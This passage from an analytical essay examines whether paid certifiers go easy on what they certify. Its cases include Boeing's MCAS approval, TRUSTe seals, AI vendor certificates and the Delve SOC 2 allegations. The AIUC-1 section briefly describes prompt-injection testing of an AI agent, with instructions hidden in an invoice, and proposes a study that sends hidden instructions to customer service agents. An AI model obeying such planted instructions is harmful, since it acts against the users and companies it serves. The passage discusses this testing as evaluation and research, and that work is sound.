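MCAS originally worked only at high speed. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behavior near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it more power to move the stabilizer. Boeing had analyzed possible failures for Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any version after C. Boeing had decided that the assessment needed no update because high speed was the critical case.

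The assessment also relied on pilots to correct a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A pilot who took ten seconds, as Boeing's own had, would face more than twice that. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming, and the reviewers found no study to support it. Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would undo each in turn. A Lion Air crew survived the same fault on the airplane's previous flight, but only after a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told them which switches to use.

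The probabilities depended on assumptions too. Under the usual rule, a hazardous failure may occur no more than once in ten million flight hours. Boeing multiplied the chance of an MCAS failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the airplane would be in a particular part of its flight envelope at the time. MCAS itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

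The reviewers objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance meant for choosing flight tests. The multiplication is also valid only if the failure is harmless the rest of the time, but both airplanes crashed after ordinary takeoffs.

The rules for updating an old design made the problem harder to see. A maker has to assess what it changed and whatever the change affects. Boeing had not changed the angle sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the assessment even though they affected MCAS. The reviewers recommended that assessments also cover areas "affecting a change".

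FAA staff received descriptions of MCAS in pieces, spread across several documents and groups of people. The reviewers believed that if the agency's specialists had understood MCAS, they would probably have asked for further analysis that would have revealed the danger. A more skilled or more independent examiner reading the same file might well have missed the danger too, because the file did not properly describe the system Boeing was about to sell.

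The MAX also had a plainer software fault, of the kind that DO-178C is meant to prevent. The approved design included an alert to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. The alert was inoperative on more than 80% of the airplanes because the software enabled it only on those with an optional display. Boeing tested the software in 2015 but did not notice the fault. It discovered the fault in August 2017 and planned to wait until 2020 to fix it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 airplanes without a working alert. The FAA said that its safety rules did not require the alert, but that every MAX had to have a working one because it was part of the approved design.

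### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Under the agency's Organization Designation Authorization program, a company can set up a unit whose members check designs and tests against the rules and make official findings. Boeing pays the members of its unit, but they are supposed to represent the FAA.

The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans and handed over more as the project continued. It originally kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own staff, then delegated those too. By 2019 Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing airliner program.

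In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed the unit's members. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. More than 520 people took part. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Among those who had perceived pressure, 80% had perceived it more than once. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out that 97% understood how to report undue pressure, but that does not much help members who are afraid to report it.

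The survey recorded perceptions, so it doesn't measure how often pressure changed a decision, and it covered more than the MAX. Still, it was Boeing's own survey, and the international reviewers separately reported signs of undue pressure. They found that a member with a question had to try to settle it inside Boeing's unit before involving the FAA's experts. The House investigators documented four cases on the MAX in which members failed to represent the FAA's interests. At least four members knew about the ten-second simulator test, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Not all of this conduct broke FAA rules.

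Boeing had a strong financial motive to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 airplanes and had options for 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Experiments on auditors' incentives suggest that much smaller sums can influence judgment.

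The House report calls the outcome "regulatory capture". Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But part of the evidence for capture comes from FAA employees. In a February 2020 draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of respondents thought safety concerns would not be addressed, and 43% thought the FAA delegated too much. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor, including on lightning protection for the 787. Ending delegation would not stop managers from doing this, because those specialists already worked for the government.

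Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. Even after the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found Boeing's handling of MCAS compliant. The international reviewers agreed that the FAA had followed the procedure for updating an old design, but they questioned whether the MAX met several technical rules. For instance, if MCAS counted as a system for identifying stalls, its dependence on one sensor would not meet the accepted guidance.

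### The case for delegation

Aviation authorities in most countries delegate some of their certification work, and the safety record described above came from the same system that approved the MAX. Boeing's engineers know its airplanes far better than a government inspector could. In March 2019 Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

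The Joint Authorities Technical Review took no position on whether the FAA should delegate. It said the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the agency stays properly involved, and it recommended more experienced FAA engineers and better protection for company employees who act for the agency. This seems right to me, but it means delegation saves a regulator less than it appears to. The FAA had delegated the MCAS documents without understanding MCAS, and it still needs enough people who understand the airplane to know which questions to keep for themselves.

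### The 2020 law and what Boeing has regained

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Makers of airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and those employees may speak to the agency directly. A company supervisor who interferes with their work breaks the law. Before the FAA delegates a review of a safety assessment, it must check the assessment's assumptions about how people will behave, such as the four-second response.

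The law also barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. The MAX has no such system, because the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that adding one would be impractical and too expensive. When that deadline arrived, Congress exempted the remaining MAX models in return for other improvements, including an additional source of data on the airplane's angle. The FAA certified one of those models, the MAX 10, in October 2026, and its approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

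Boeing has also regained the power to issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished airplane needs before delivery. The FAA took this power away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing and FAA inspectors issue certificates for some airplanes in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, the two produced "comparable production quality findings" (FAA, 2026), and on July 20, 2026, Boeing regained the power for all new MAX and 787 airplanes.

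Having Boeing and the FAA issue certificates in alternating weeks was a sensible trial, and few certifiers have tried anything like it. But the FAA's announcement gave no figures, and Boeing's staff knew the agency was comparing their work with its own. Matching the FAA's inspectors is also not a very high standard. In January 2024, when the FAA was issuing every MAX certificate itself, a panel blew out of an almost new Alaska Airlines MAX because Boeing's workers had left out the bolts that held it in place.

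Airways noted that the restored power covers individual airplanes, not design approval. The trial therefore could not test the kind of delegation that failed with MCAS. Design approval falls under Boeing's broader authorization, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025.

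## Certificates sold to web and AI vendors

Boeing could not sell an airliner without certification, but most certificates that software companies show customers are voluntary. A company buys one when it expects the certificate to bring in business, which affects who applies. The privacy seals that websites began to display in the late 1990s are an early example of this going badly.

### TRUSTe

TRUSTe sold the best-known seal. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year to display it, often on the pages where customers signed up or paid. Microsoft and eBay were members.

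Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it. He used data on how sites behaved from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its systems typed a different email address into every form they found and counted the messages that arrived. They also downloaded programs, installed each on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Edelman matched the results to the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter rival, BBBOnLine, for about half a million popular sites.

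| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites on the full list. The odds that a site was trustworthy were about 39 to 1 on the full list and 17.5 to 1 among sites with the seal. The seal therefore multiplied the odds by about 0.45, and a customer would have done better to treat it as a warning. Even the lax certifier in the invented example at the start, which passed 60% of unsound vendors, had a multiplier of 1.6.

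Giving an email address to one member, Maxmoolah, led to 485 messages a week. Another member made advertising software that reinstalled itself after users removed it, sometimes disguised as a printer driver.

TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways than simple ones. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The link weakened but remained statistically significant. He also disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Edelman argued in a plainer summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, that if SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe disagreed about a site, most users would side with SiteAdvisor.

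TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements could be consistent with Edelman's findings. A 12% refusal rate doesn't show which applicants TRUSTe refused, and a site can improve its privacy policy and still send spam. TRUSTe's rules were mostly about disclosing how a site used personal information. They didn't limit how many emails a site sent or bar it from offering spyware, so many of the 50 sites may have met the standard.

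### Why a lax seal attracts weak firms

A well-known shop gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, while an unknown site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses gains much more. If the certifier relies mainly on what applicants say about themselves, as TRUSTe tended to, the bad site pays the same fee as the good one and doesn't have to change its business. With a strict certifier, the bad site would also have to give up the income from selling addresses.

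Edelman suggests that customers are slow to notice that the seal means little, so weak firms can profit for years from the reputation of the first members before the seal stops being worth buying. TRUSTe's early members were reputable companies that preferred a private seal to regulation. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no record of how the sites had behaved in earlier years, though, so he had to assume they hadn't changed.

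BBBOnLine had about three dozen rules on privacy and required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had requirements of its own. Its members look better than average: three were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the other sites' rate. Chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Among the complicated sites, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine turns negative, though not significantly. The evidence that the stricter seal worked is weak, but the seal was clearly harder to sell. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants when it closed the program to new ones, while the lax seal's program continued.

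### The rechecks that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe rarely punished its members. It revoked two certificates in its first ten years, by Edelman's account, and decided that none of 3,416 complaints it received from 2003 on required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe had also promised to recertify every member each year. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, accused it of failing to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 (FTC 2015). The agency also alleged that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a nonprofit after becoming a for-profit company. TRUSTe settled in November 2014 without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing and paid $200,000, about a year's fees from 25 members at the top rate. Its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had done the reviews in most cases.

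The FTC's case against TRUSTe was about broken promises, and the agency did not have to show that any site had a seal it didn't deserve. The FTC had endorsed private seals in 1999, and when its chairwoman announced the settlement, she said, "Self-regulation plays an important role in helping to protect consumers." The final order barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process but didn't set a standard for the seal.

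### What AI vendors show buyers

AI companies now offer business customers several documents that serve a similar purpose. The three below differ considerably in what the auditor examines.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) |
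| Who approves the auditor | State accountancy boards, with periodic review by other accountants | National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the US | AIUC |
| What the auditor examines | A company's controls over its systems and data | How an organization manages its AI | A particular AI agent and the safeguards around it |
| How often | Usually a new report every year | Usually a three-year certificate with yearly visits | A yearly certificate with tests every quarter |
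| Some holders | OpenAI, Anthropic | Anthropic, KPMG | KPMG, Cursor, Harvey, Lovable |

SOC 2 is the document American buyers ask for most. A licensed accounting firm examines a company's controls, such as who can reach customer data and how the company handles a break-in, and gives its opinion in a report, which isn't strictly a certificate. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a certain date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

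The company describes its own system and lists its own controls, much as the maker of a security chip writes its own security target. Two clean reports can therefore cover different things, and a buyer has to read them to find out, which many apparently don't do. Once a vendor hands over the report, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on," according to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication.

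ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for certifying vendors, an approach the FDA tried in its precertification pilot. The auditor checks that the vendor has a working system for managing AI, with people responsible for it, risk assessments and procedures for fixing problems. Sensiba, an accounting firm that issues these certificates, lists fairness, transparency, security and reliability among the subjects covered. The standard doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy or safety for models, so a vendor could follow a careful process and still release a model that a buyer would consider too risky.

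Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Schellman, which calls itself the first body ANAB accredited for this standard, issued it. A buyer cannot learn from that certificate or a SOC 2 report what harm malicious users could do with a frontier model. Assessing that risk is a matter for outside audits of the developer.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing the product. It applies to AI agents, which can take actions such as issuing a refund or editing a company's code. Fieldguide (2026) describes AIUC as a provider of "certification, auditing, and insurance for AI agents." Fieldguide's own software for auditors has the certificate. Stanford, MIT, the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE helped develop the standard.

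KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had its agent aIQ Capture certified in 2026. The trade publication CFO Dive reported that the agent went through more than 900 technical tests. Some checked whether it made things up or produced unsafe content. Others used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an invoice. KPMG said the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

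This is more informative than a statement that the company has a policy on prompt injection. But an agent with "no critical or major" faults may still have any number of lesser ones. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out failures in use. If an agent fails once in every 1,000 requests and the tests are a random sample of those requests, it has about a 41% chance of passing 900 tests without a failure (0.999^900 ≈ 0.41). At 100,000 requests a month, it would then fail about 100 times a month. Real testers choose hard cases rather than a random sample, which makes a pass more impressive, but an attacker can try things that the testers didn't think of.

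Quarterly retesting is frequent compared with the other schemes, and it suits a product whose maker can replace the underlying model between tests, although three months is still a long time for some agents. TRUSTe's record suggests that buyers should ask for the date and results of the latest test instead of assuming it took place.

The main objection to AIUC-1 is that one firm, AIUC, writes the standard, decides which auditors may use it and sells insurance related to it. AIUC presumably does better when more companies want its certificate, and a standard that most applicants failed would be unpopular. With ISO/IEC 42001, separate organizations do these jobs, so a certifier that fails too many applicants can't lose its accreditation for annoying the people who wrote the standard. The Election Assistance Commission also combines several roles, but it is a public agency with no product to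 sell.

Part of AIUC's answer is that other firms do the auditing. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other auditors. Rajiv Dattani, an AIUC co-founder, said KPMG's agent went through "independent adversarial testing." AIUC also consults a consortium of corporate security executives, who have to deal with the consequences of the agents they buy. The consortium had more than 60 members when Schellman became the first auditor and more than 250 by the time KPMG announced its certificate.

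These arrangements help with the audits but don't make the auditors independent of AIUC, which can presumably withdraw their authorization. KPMG is joining the consortium as a certified company, so the members are not all buyers. Its experience could be useful, but its membership also gives a certificate holder some influence over the standard.

The other part of the answer is insurance. AIUC's founders have argued since its launch in 2025 that an insurer has good reason to set a demanding standard, because it pays when an agent fails. This is an advantage over TRUSTe, which told users in its terms not to rely on its seal at all. The size of that advantage depends on who bears the losses. If AIUC arranges policies for a commission and other companies pay the claims, a bad certificate costs AIUC much less. An insurer also has little reason to care about harm that its policies exclude or that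 affects people who are unlikely to sue.

KPMG's figures come from tests done for the certificate, so they can't show whether certified agents later fail less often than others. That would require a comparison like Edelman's, which should be easier to do for agents than for websites. A researcher could send the same hidden instructions to a few hundred customer service agents, count how many obeyed, and only then look up which ones had certificates. Careful companies may be more likely to volunteer for AIUC-1, so a lower failure rate among certified agents would not prove that certification had improved them. That selection would be much less likely to explain a result like TRUSTe's, where certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

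### The Delve allegations

The most serious accusations about certificates in this market concern SOC 2. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 by two MIT dropouts, sold software for getting through security audits quickly and reached a valuation of $300 million. In March 2026 an anonymous group of former customers accused it of faking compliance on a large scale (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). Delve denied this in *Response to Misleading Claims* and then in a longer statement by its chief executive, Kaushik, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*.

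| Subject | Allegation | Delve's answer | Not in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' conclusions | Delve wrote them before any auditor saw the evidence | Licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports | Delve supplied draft reports |
| Similar wording | Delve copied nearly everything from one template | Standard controls and auditors' templates make overlap normal | Delve used templates |
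| Board minutes and policies | Delve gave customers fake evidence | These were starting points for customers to edit | Delve supplied pre-filled versions |
| Audit firms | They approved reports without real checks | They were established, independent firms | Delve later said it was removing some firms |
| The leaked files | Delve left a spreadsheet open to the public | An attacker posing as a customer took the data | The spreadsheet was Delve's |

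The spreadsheet led to 494 draft SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver found that 493 of them shared an oddly worded sentence about security software. The shared sentence is weak evidence by itself because, as Delve said, companies with similar systems may well buy the same standard set of controls.

The test results are harder to explain. Of the 494 drafts, 259 were for Type II reports, in which the auditor is supposed to say how each control worked over several months. All 259 said that there had been no security incidents, no significant changes to people or their roles, and no departing customers, so the auditor could not test the controls for those events. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word every time. Even if each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about one in 590,000.

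According to DeepDelver, some drafts also contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had filled in a description of its own company. A template can reasonably list the controls in advance, but not the test results. Delve replied that auditors had provided the templates. If so, the auditors rather than Delve may have written the conclusions in advance, which would be no better for a buyer relying on the report.

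The leaked reports were drafts, however, and can't show how often, if ever, an auditor started from a poor draft, did the tests and corrected the text. Comparing them with the final reports and the auditors' working papers would show this. DeepDelver is also anonymous and plainly hostile to Delve. Delve blames the leak on a "coordinated, targeted cyberattack", but in an earlier email that DeepDelver reproduces, it said human error had made the document public.

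Kaushik conceded more in a later statement than in the first reply. He apologized to customers, said that Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard, and offered all active customers free repeat audits. Delve also stopped any automation that interacted with auditors' work. None of this is an admission that the reports were fake, but the expense of offering free audits to every active customer suggests that Delve was responding to more than a smear campaign.

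DeepDelver also reports that their own company, one of the customers, bargained the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certificate and a penetration test included. It then adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. The company had paid for a document that would satisfy its own clients, and it got one. Those clients had the most to lose if the document was wrong, but they had no part in choosing the auditor.

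Delve quickly lost business partners. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped it, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, left Delve after a malware incident and sought new certificates with another company's help, as TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve* reported. On March 28, a Delve employee came forward as a whistleblower, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026). These events show a loss of confidence in Delve, but they are not findings by a court or regulator.

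IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies relying on flawed certificates may themselves be liable. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) links Delve to a class action over a data breach at Mercor, an AI data supplier. The suit, filed in April 2026, accuses Mercor of failing to maintain basic security but is not a ruling on Delve's conduct.

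### How accountants check one another

The accountants' professional body has addressed the practice without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that SOC 2 audits must respond to each client's own risks. Audits that don't, and as a result have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, are "nonconforming." This weakens the defense that standardization is normal, at least for the auditor's part of the work. Whether it applies to any of Delve's audit firms depends on what they did after receiving the drafts.

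In peer review, one accounting firm examines another's work. California requires firms to undergo it every three years to renew their licenses, according to the state's Peer Review Oversight Committee. But copied reports are hard to catch this way, because each one can look good on its own. The AICPA now tells reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's audits seem implausibly quick, the reviewer may pull about five from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. From June 2026, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early and offer them help.

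A new audit firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrolls in the AICPA program, as Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out, and buyers may mistake enrollment for a sign of quality. The delay is sensible because reviewers need finished work to examine. But a firm that produced reports as fast as Delve's customers wanted them could issue hundreds before anyone compared any two of them.

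The AICPA has since proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria and is accepting comments until mid-January 2027. It is also working with a partner on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, according to the Journal of Accountancy, so buyers may soon have another certificate to compare with AIUC-1.

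## Whether certifiers paid by vendors go easy on them

Delve's customers chose and paid for their own audits, and most of the schemes covered so far work similarly. It is hard to tell from those schemes whether this makes examiners lenient, because they rarely include comparable examiners paid by someone else. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers randomly selected half of the factories and changed how their auditors were chosen and paid.

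### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visits in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. Under the original system, the plant hired and paid the auditor. As safeguards, audit teams needed relevant degrees and fresh approval every two years, and a firm could lose its certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost the auditor about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

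*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the more accurate half of the auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter receiving 35,000.

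Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Estimated share of violations that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |

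Under the old system about 44% of readings broke the limit, but auditors reported only about 16% as violations. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The last row is a rough calculation from the trial's figures and assumes that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as a violation. On that assumption, the two groups of auditors passed violations at rates close to those of the invented certifiers at the start, which passed 60% and 10% of unsound vendors.

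The trial also helps to show whether the auditors' errors came from motive or a lack of skill. Honest mistakes should make some readings too high and others too low, but under the old system 73% of the auditors' readings for soot and dust were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Only 19% of the repeat readings were in that range. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, which a lack of skill can't explain.

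Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could be chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations.

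### Why the trial can't show which reform worked

Each plant got either none of the package or all four parts: random assignment, central pay, repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus. Testing every combination would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few in each to measure any effect well.

Some of the parts might also have no effect on their own. If an auditor is paid more but nobody checks the work, the auditor can keep the money. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency is still valuable even when somebody checks a few readings. Randomly assigned auditors still couldn't afford to take the measurements without a realistic fee.

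Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while reports from the other plants hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think the bonus improved accuracy, but they had no group that got the other reforms without it, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. A government that copies only the random assignment therefore can't count on the 80% reduction.

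### Garages that compete for drivers

Vehicle inspections offer evidence on one part of the problem, customers' freedom to go elsewhere. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price the state fixes. The garages make much more money from repairs than from tests, and have a reason to keep drivers happy. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

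*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million car tests at more than 11,000 garages. For each additional garage within 0.2 miles, the pass rate was less than 0.1 percentage points higher. About 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to passing roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

The effect is small, but the details suggest cheating. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of city governments and utilities, did not become more lenient when there were other garages nearby. The effect also appeared almost entirely in cars from 2000 or earlier. A mechanic can cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes and testing it before its computer has finished its checks again. This was harder in newer cars because the rules allowed only one unfinished check, compared with two in older cars.

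The researchers had to infer leniency from pass rates, because they didn't run an experiment and nobody retested the cars. The study also can't show what happens when a garage has no real competition, because most New York drivers can easily find another garage.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) examines what happened in Chile when a new car inspection firm entered an area. The government decides how many firms may operate in each area, and about half the areas have only one. Across 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, the existing firms' pass rate on emissions tests rose from 90% to about 95% after a competitor entered, so they rejected about half as many cars. The increase was largest when a monopoly ended. The paper also applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, and found almost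 no effect, despite other evidence of cheating there. New York's small figure may therefore mean that its garages were already lenient.

Drivers in Chile paid for their inspections whether or not they could choose the firm. That suggests being able to choose the examiner affects leniency more than who pays, though a monopolist may be lenient for other reasons, such as bribes. The distinction matters for the FDA, which collects fees from device makers but faces no competitor they could use instead.

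### The fake hip

In 2012 two British publications, the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph*, tested the certifiers directly. Medical devices sold in Europe need approval from a "notified body", an organization that a national government has authorized to assess them. The journalists invented an all-metal hip implant, based on one that its maker had recalled worldwide, and presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). They posed as representatives of a Chinese company, and *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes one of their meetings, which took place in Seoul.

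Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the hip implant, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. A representative of one body said they were on the side of the manufacturer, not the patients. That body also reportedly varied its fee depending on whether the product passed, which would give it a direct financial stake in the result.

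Some certifiers disputed the story. A spokesman for SGS said its technical review would have caught the hip's problems, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. This may be true, since a certifier can make promises to win a customer and still review the device properly later. The approvals were provisional, so the test can't show how many certifiers would have issued a final certificate. The journalists also didn't have a public agency review the same file for comparison. They concluded that most notified bodies lacked the capacity to challenge a maker's data, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk's *Deborah Cohen, BMJ investigator*. If so, some of the leniency came from a lack of skill.

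A sample of fourteen is small and perhaps unrepresentative. But a maker needed only one approval to sell across Europe, so it could look for the most lenient certifier, as the reporters did.

### What keeps paid certifiers honest

Many certifiers have a reputation to protect. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence in a related study that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But a certifier benefits most from its reputation among the people who choose it, and they may prefer a lenient one. In Chile, pass rates began to rise at least six months before a new competitor opened, which suggests that existing firms were building a reputation for easy passes in advance. Credit rating agencies have much bigger reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed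 more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

The threat of punishment presumably deters some cheating too. In 2010, New York's motor vehicle department inspected garages nearly 7,000 times, sometimes undercover. It revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109 that year, affecting between 1% and 2% of garages. Nobody knows how lenient the garages would have been without these checks. In the earlier cases, it is harder to find certifiers being held liable to the people who rely on their certificates. The eClinicalWorks settlement, for instance, made the company and some of its staff pay, but not the certifier that had passed its software.

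Professional standards or fear of losing their certification may explain why Gujarat's auditors reported any violations under the old system, when reporting none would have been cheaper and more popular. But the required degrees and regular renewals weren't enough to ensure accurate reports, since the auditors still passed most violations.

Public inspectors are sometimes much stricter than private ones. In a California study cited by Barahona and colleagues, state officials rejected cars more than twice as often as private garages did. But a public body can also be ineffective. Manufacturers in Gujarat complained that the regulator had never acted on the audit reports, according to a Harvard Kennedy School (2016) teaching case, and in 2010 the state's High Court ordered it to start using them. The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections of the plants. These improved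 compliance only modestly, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up, according to a grant summary on Grantome. And at the FAA, managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor, although the government paid both the managers and the specialists.

### Capture in the earlier cases

| Case | Who chose the tester | Who paid | Who could read the results | Who found the main escaped defect |
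|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting machines (ImageCast X) | The maker | The maker | Anyone, but not the list of deficiencies | Computer scientists, with a court's permission |
| AI medical devices | The FDA, for most devices | Taxpayers and makers | Anyone, in summary | No single defect; makers began nearly all recalls |
| DNA software (FST) | The laboratory tested its own program | New York City | State reviewers, and later the defense | Defense experts, after a court order |
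| Health records (eClinicalWorks) | The maker | The maker | Anyone, for the usability reports | A technician who had worked for a customer |
| Security chips (ROCA) | The maker | The maker | The certifier; the public saw a shorter version | University researchers |
| Aircraft (MCAS) | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Boeing | The FAA | Crash investigators, though a Boeing pilot had seen the danger in 2012 |
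| Privacy seals (TRUSTe) | The website | The website | Only TRUSTe and the website | An outside researcher |
| SOC 2 reports (Delve) | The vendor, through Delve | The vendor | Clients who received a copy | Former customers, whose claims Delve disputes |

The company under examination paid in six of the eight cases, which leaves too few others for the table to show whether paying made the testers lenient. The last column shows that no certifier found the main defect by rechecking its own work. Those who found the defects were mostly outsiders, and two groups of them needed a judge's help to get access.

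The FAA is the best-documented case of capture, although even an independent examiner might have approved MCAS based on the information Boeing supplied. TRUSTe skipped rechecks, which looks like capture because it suited the members who paid TRUSTe, but skipping them also saved TRUSTe money.

In other cases, certifiers are only suspected of favoring the clients who paid them. Nobody has established that payment changed the conclusions of the FDA's private reviewers, the voting-machine laboratories or Delve's auditors.

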